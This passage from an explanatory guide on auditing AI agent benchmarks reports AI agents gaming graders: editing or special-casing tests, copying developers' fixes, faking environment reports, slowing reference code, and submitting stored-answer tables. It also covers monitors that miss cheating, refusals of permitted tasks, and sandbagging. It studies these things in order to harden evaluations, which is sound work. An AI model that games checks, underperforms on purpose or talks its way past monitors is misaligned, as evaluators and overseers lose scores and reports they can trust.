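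A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although *BLUEX v2* and *Rating the Pitch* both describe agreement between people as the practical ceiling. Suppose each expert independently has a 90% chance of giving the verdict that most experts would give. Two experts then agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with each of them 90% of the time. The finance judges may have done something like this. A judge that agrees with an expert less often than a second expert does, as in *BLUEX v2*, is still an inferior substitute for the second expert.

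High agreement shows that trained people apply a criterion in the same way, but not that the criterion measures the right thing. Experts with similar training may make the same mistake, as model judges do. Low agreement is more informative for the designer. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that, for holistic grades of how well models followed instructions, model judges agreed with the human grade significantly more often when all three human annotators agreed. When a judge disagrees with one person, the cause may therefore be an ambiguous item, and a designer with only one human label can't tell that from a mistake by the judge.

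At least two experts should grade every item in the labelled sample independently, and the evaluator should report results separately for items they agree on and items they don't. If they disagree because of careless reading, a third expert can settle the label. If they read the criterion differently, the designer should rewrite it and have them grade again. Some disagreements will remain because the experts value different things. One may want the tenant's letter to recommend a quick settlement, and another may want it to recommend going to court. The evaluator can then report the score under each standard, since correcting the judge can't settle which expert is right.

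## Auditing passes and repairing the evaluation

Even a careful designer can overlook a leftover file or a gap in the tests, so an evaluation needs testing too. This means first grading submissions that the designer already knows should pass or fail, and later reading transcripts of real attempts.

### Checks before release

For the median task, a designer could run these submissions through the grader:

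| Submission | Right verdict | Likely fault if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fail | The grader gives credit by default |
| The original faulty function | fail | No test covers the bug |
| The reference solution | pass | The tests or the environment are broken |
| A correct function written differently | pass | The tests require one particular design |
| A function that always returns 2.5 | fail | The tests use too few inputs |
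| Work by an agent told to pass without solving the task | fail | The grader trusts something the agent controls |

The first five checks take minutes and give definite answers. The sixth is open-ended, because an attacker that fails may have been too weak or given up too soon.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) ran the sixth check on 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each task's description and told them to pass without solving it, but the models couldn't read the grader's code. Because an agent told to cheat sometimes solves the task anyway, a model judge reviewed the 4,848 passing attempts, and it classified 75% as exploits. The exploits covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found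 no false alarms.

The 16% figure depends on the attackers as well as the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this audit found exploits in 13 of 89 tasks. A few months later, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reported exploits in 47 of 89, again using three leading models that couldn't see the grader's code. The tasks are unlikely to have become so much worse, so stronger attackers, more attempts or a less strict judge would better explain the difference.

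### Pairing an attacker with a repairer

One task in the audit asks the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The grader relied on what the agent's own machine reported about its installed software, running programs and display settings. Agents found three separate ways to fake those reports, so blocking one would have left the other two. Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the attack after every repair, in a loop with three roles:

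1. An attacker tries up to three times to get full marks without doing the task.
2. A repairer studies the successful attempt and changes the grader to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change.
4. The attacker tries again. The loop ends when all three attempts fail or after ten rounds.

Without the solver, the repairer could stop every exploit by making the grader reject everything.

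The attacker in the loop can read the grader's code, which an agent under test can't. This helped on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast code for graphics processors. Its score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. Both programs ran in the same process, so an agent could raise its score by slowing the reference down. On one task, 49 attackers without the grader's code all missed this flaw, but attackers with the code exploited it twice. Repairers also share their changes, because many tasks use the same grading code.

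A fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran the KernelBench loop. The researchers then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro try 15 published exploits, and its success rate fell from 62% before the repair to 0% after it. Without hints, its rate fell from 76% to 0%, and that of Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 61% to 0%. All of these figures come from one task, but the other 99 tasks use the same grader. The 62% covers 133 attacks, which are far from independent because there were about nine per exploit. If the 15 exploits were a random sample of all possible exploits, zero successes would still be compatible with about 18% of all possible exploits working.

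The repaired grader also rejected every honest solution at first. To save computing time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the solver. It didn't use the standard method shown in the task instructions, so the repairer blocked that method without detecting a problem. The reported result depends on a correction the researchers then made outside the loop. They showed the repairer some failed honest attempts, and it relaxed the grader. Honest pass rates rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, while attack success stayed at zero.

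On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where a model acted as the solver, the gains were smaller:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a published exploit that succeeded | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeeded | 39% | 17% |
| Tasks on which at least one of three such attacks succeeded | 56% | 30% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

The last row shows that the repairs also eliminated about a seventh of the honest passes. In one task, the repairer added a check on intermediate calculations. This stopped agents from faking the result, but it also failed sound solutions that had changed the formula.

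Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test environment, this looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the designer has to rebuild the environment or drop the task.

### Tests that contradict the task

A designer can also measure cheating directly by making honest success impossible, as *ImpossibleBench* does (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). For the median function, the task description would stay the same, but the test would expect 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A correct function returns 2.5 and fails, so an agent can pass only by violating the description, for instance by editing the test or treating that list as a special case. The pass rate is then the cheating rate, and no judge has to read a transcript.

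Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests of SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. It either changed one expected value or added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept only tasks where both the reference fix and an empty patch failed the new tests, which removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed value and 3.4% of those with a contradiction.

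The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave them unchanged and to stop if they found a flawed one. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with a contradiction. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed value, it passed only 2.9%.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks under looser instructions and on 1% under the strictest. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

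Some passes may not be cheating. In ordinary work, a test that disagrees with the description can reflect what the user wants, as SWE-bench's hidden tests sometimes do. The instruction to follow the description removes most of this excuse. I still trust the comparisons between set-ups more than the absolute rates, which also come from 2025 models. A designer can borrow the method by mixing a few impossible tasks into an ordinary benchmark and inspecting the harness if a model passes any of them.

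### Visible and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared results on tests the agent could see with results on tests it couldn't. Their 30 tasks ask for whole programs, from a 1,500-line reader for the JSON format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. Each visible test covers one feature, and the hidden tests combine features as the task description requires. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

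$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores. Large gaps were more common on large programs. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

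Asked to write a C compiler in one task, OpenAI's Codex submitted a 2,900-line table of stored answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score, which was the table.

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. When they inspected the code, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest but less skilled programmer could get the same result, because the hidden tests are harder as well as unseen.

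A designer could separate the two explanations with another hidden set that tests single features, like the visible tests. If $s_{\text{single}}$ is the pass rate on that set, then

$$\Delta = (s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{single}}) + (s_{\text{single}} - s_{\text{hidden}}).$$

The first difference shows how far the agent fitted its program to the tests it saw. The second shows how much harder it was for the agent to combine features. The first difference would be large for the table of stored answers, and the second would probably be large for the database.

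### Scale AI's audit of passing transcripts

After releasing an evaluation, the evaluator can examine how real agents passed it. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro, which their employer, Scale AI, created.

A program first searches each transcript for warning signs, such as commands that read the project's history. A model judge then reads the transcript and labels the pass as legitimate, unearned or a violation. To count as a violation, an unearned pass needs evidence of a specific cheating method, of intent, and of an effect on the grade. One agent, for example, wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. The judges called that pass unearned but not a violation. A second judge challenges each label,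 and if the two disagree, another model decides. This process changed 7.9% of the labels.

The results for SWE-bench Pro form two series, which used different tasks and harnesses:

| Model | Passed tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 2% | 1–7% |
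| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

Comparisons within a series are also uncertain, because Luo and colleagues didn't match the configurations. Some agents may have had access to the project's history or the internet when others didn't. Most of the recent fall came from one category, the unauthorised use of reference solutions and hidden test data. Across the five benchmarks, that count dropped from 84 for Sol to 1 for Astra, and from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1. The newer models may have stopped looking for solutions, or their harnesses may have contained none to find. An evaluator could investigate this by counting failed searches, but those may appear in failing transcripts, which the audit left out.

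The earlier rise is more convincing because of how the two models were tested. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, and a violation in any passing attempt counted, whereas Fable 5 had only one attempt. The extra attempts should have raised Opus's rate, but Fable's was still three times as high.

Violations can also reverse a ranking. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 36. Excluding tasks with violations, Fable 5 passed 13 and Fable 5.1 passed 32. But 13 is a lower bound on Fable 5's ability, like the clean solve rates in Dreadnode's study.

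The strict definition of a violation leaves out many doubtful passes. GPT-5.1 had violations on only 2 tasks, but the judges called its passes on another 29 unearned. Counting both, the rate rose from 30% for GPT-5.1 to 70% for Sol, a much smaller increase than the rise from 2% to 68% for violations alone.

### Why blocking one route is not enough

Once an audit finds a violation, the evaluator has to remove what made it possible. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent copied the developers' fix from the project's history. A settings file listed the commit that contained the fix, but the harness never used that entry, so deleting it would have changed nothing. The evaluator had to remove the fix from the environment the agent used.

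Luo and colleagues then replay the recorded exploit, which shows whether that particular route is closed. In another task, a repair passed this check, although a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine. When the researchers ran new agents, one of seven attempts found the copy. Their cycle therefore has four steps:

1. Patch the part of the environment that gave access to the answer.
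2. Replay the recorded exploit, which must fail, and run the reference solution, which must pass.
3. Have agents make fresh attempts at the repaired task.
4. Audit any new passes by the original standard, and return to the first step if an agent has reached the answer another way.

Fresh attempts also show whether an agent can still solve the task honestly. One task asked for a digital description of an industrial robot, and three models had copied it from different websites, so the researchers cut off the network instead of blocking each address. Each model then had three new attempts. Fable 5 passed once, and no other model passed. If no agent passes honestly, Luo and colleagues treat the task as sealed but not yet ready for reuse.

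No agent reached the protected answers after the final repairs, but only three tasks were tested. A few attempts without a leak are also weak evidence that the repairs worked. If an agent has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leftover copy of the answers, eight independent attempts will all miss it 29% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 20 attempts.

### Relying on model judges to find cheating

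These audits reintroduce AI judges, which objective tests are meant to replace. In Scale AI's published examples, Claude Opus 5 was the first judge and GPT-5.6 Terra the second. The transcripts came from Claude and GPT models, so the judging was done partly by models from the same family as the one being judged.

However, an auditor's findings are easier to check than a judgement of quality. An auditor claiming that an agent copied a fix can cite the command that opened it and the lines that reappear in the submission. In one case, Scale AI's program measured a 78% overlap in identifiers (the names used in the code) between the official fix and the submitted patch. *Transect* (2026) describes software that links each statement in a transcript summary to its source, so a person can check an accusation without reading millions of words.

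CAISI built its transcript review around human checking. It started with oversensitive model reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search, because people can dismiss false alarms but can't assess a case they never see. The reviewers listed the numbers of the messages people should check. CAISI used several models and treated their disagreements as a sign that a rule was unclear. The reviewers became more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to flag and ignore. CAISI also stored the human verdicts so that it could test later versions of the reviewers against them.

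Human review of flagged cases removes false accusations but can't find cheating that the monitor missed. ImpossibleBench can measure these misses because every transcript that passes its tests is known to involve cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% of the cheating transcripts when used as a monitor, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, the monitors caught 86% to 89%. In one missed case, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but the agent kept giving them priority. The monitor accepted the agent's excuse that this preserved compatibility with older code.

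Scale AI's judges are newer and have a program's flags to guide them, so they may do better. But only 39 transcripts, about 1% of the total, have human labels. Two of the paper's authors labelled them independently. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, and on which of the three labels applied in 31. The judges gave the same label as the two authors in all 31. Those cases exclude the eight on which the authors disagreed, and even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 9%.

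Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested model reviewers on the related job of finding faults in benchmarks. The reviewers found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably have missed, but their performance varied greatly between benchmarks. The people who labelled the 742 test transcripts could see the models' findings, so they may have overlooked some of the faults that the models missed.

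An evaluator who finds no faults in a sample should allow for such misses. If a share $v$ of transcripts contains a fault and a reviewer catches a share $s$ of those, the chance of finding none in $n$ transcripts is

$$(1 - sv)^n.$$

To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a person who catches 80% of faults has to read about 75 transcripts and find no faults. A model that catches half the faults has to read about 120, in line with the sample sizes that Mohl and colleagues calculated.

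Where rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests letting a model judge fail the offending attempts automatically. This puts a model's opinion back into the score, and it could penalise one developer's models more than another's. It is safer to treat the judge's verdict as a lead to investigate. If the verdict is right, the evaluator can close the loophole, test the fix, and rescore every model without the judge.

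### When a low score doesn't show inability

Audits of passes can't detect a model that could have solved a task but didn't. The transcript sometimes shows why. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cybench, where scores were unexpectedly low. Low-scoring transcripts showed that agents had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because the models phrased them differently. The guide comes from AISI, CAISI, METR and others, and draws on their experience with several such projects, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

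Refusals can change a result considerably. Mohl and colleagues cite an AISI review in which one model refused roughly 30% of tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. If such a model scored 35% overall, it solved half of the tasks it attempted. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could solve.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. A model might do it if it recognised the test and a high score on a dangerous skill would lead to restrictions. Evaluations can contain clues that they are tests. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of how agents respond to harmful requests, showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later.

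There is much less evidence on how often released models underperform on purpose than on how often they cheat. An agent that copies a fix leaves a command in the transcript, but a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) therefore tests detection methods on models for which the truth is known. A red team prepares the models, some of which underperform deliberately, and a blue team has to identify these sandbaggers without knowing how the red team trained them. To win outright, the blue team must put at least 90% confidence on every sandbagger and no more than 50% on any ordinary model, and support its accusations with understandable evidence. The 50% limit stops it from winning by accusing every model. Success in the game would still be only indirect evidence about models that learned to underperform without anyone intending it.

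With a real model, the evaluator can first look for odd patterns. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones, or where its scores varied widely between attempts. Multiple-choice tests also allow a statistical check. Blind guessing on 100 four-option questions has less than a one in a thousand chance of producing 10 or fewer right answers, so a model that gets only 10 right probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. A model that aims for 25, the number expected from guessing, would pass this check.

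The evaluator can also try to raise the score by removing signs that the task is a test, changing the harness, allowing more attempts, or briefly training the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. If training on a handful of examples raises the score far more than new learning could plausibly explain, the model probably had the ability already. If nothing raises the score, the model is more likely to lack the ability, but how much more likely depends on how hard the evaluator tried. A report of a low score should therefore list the methods used and the effort put into each.
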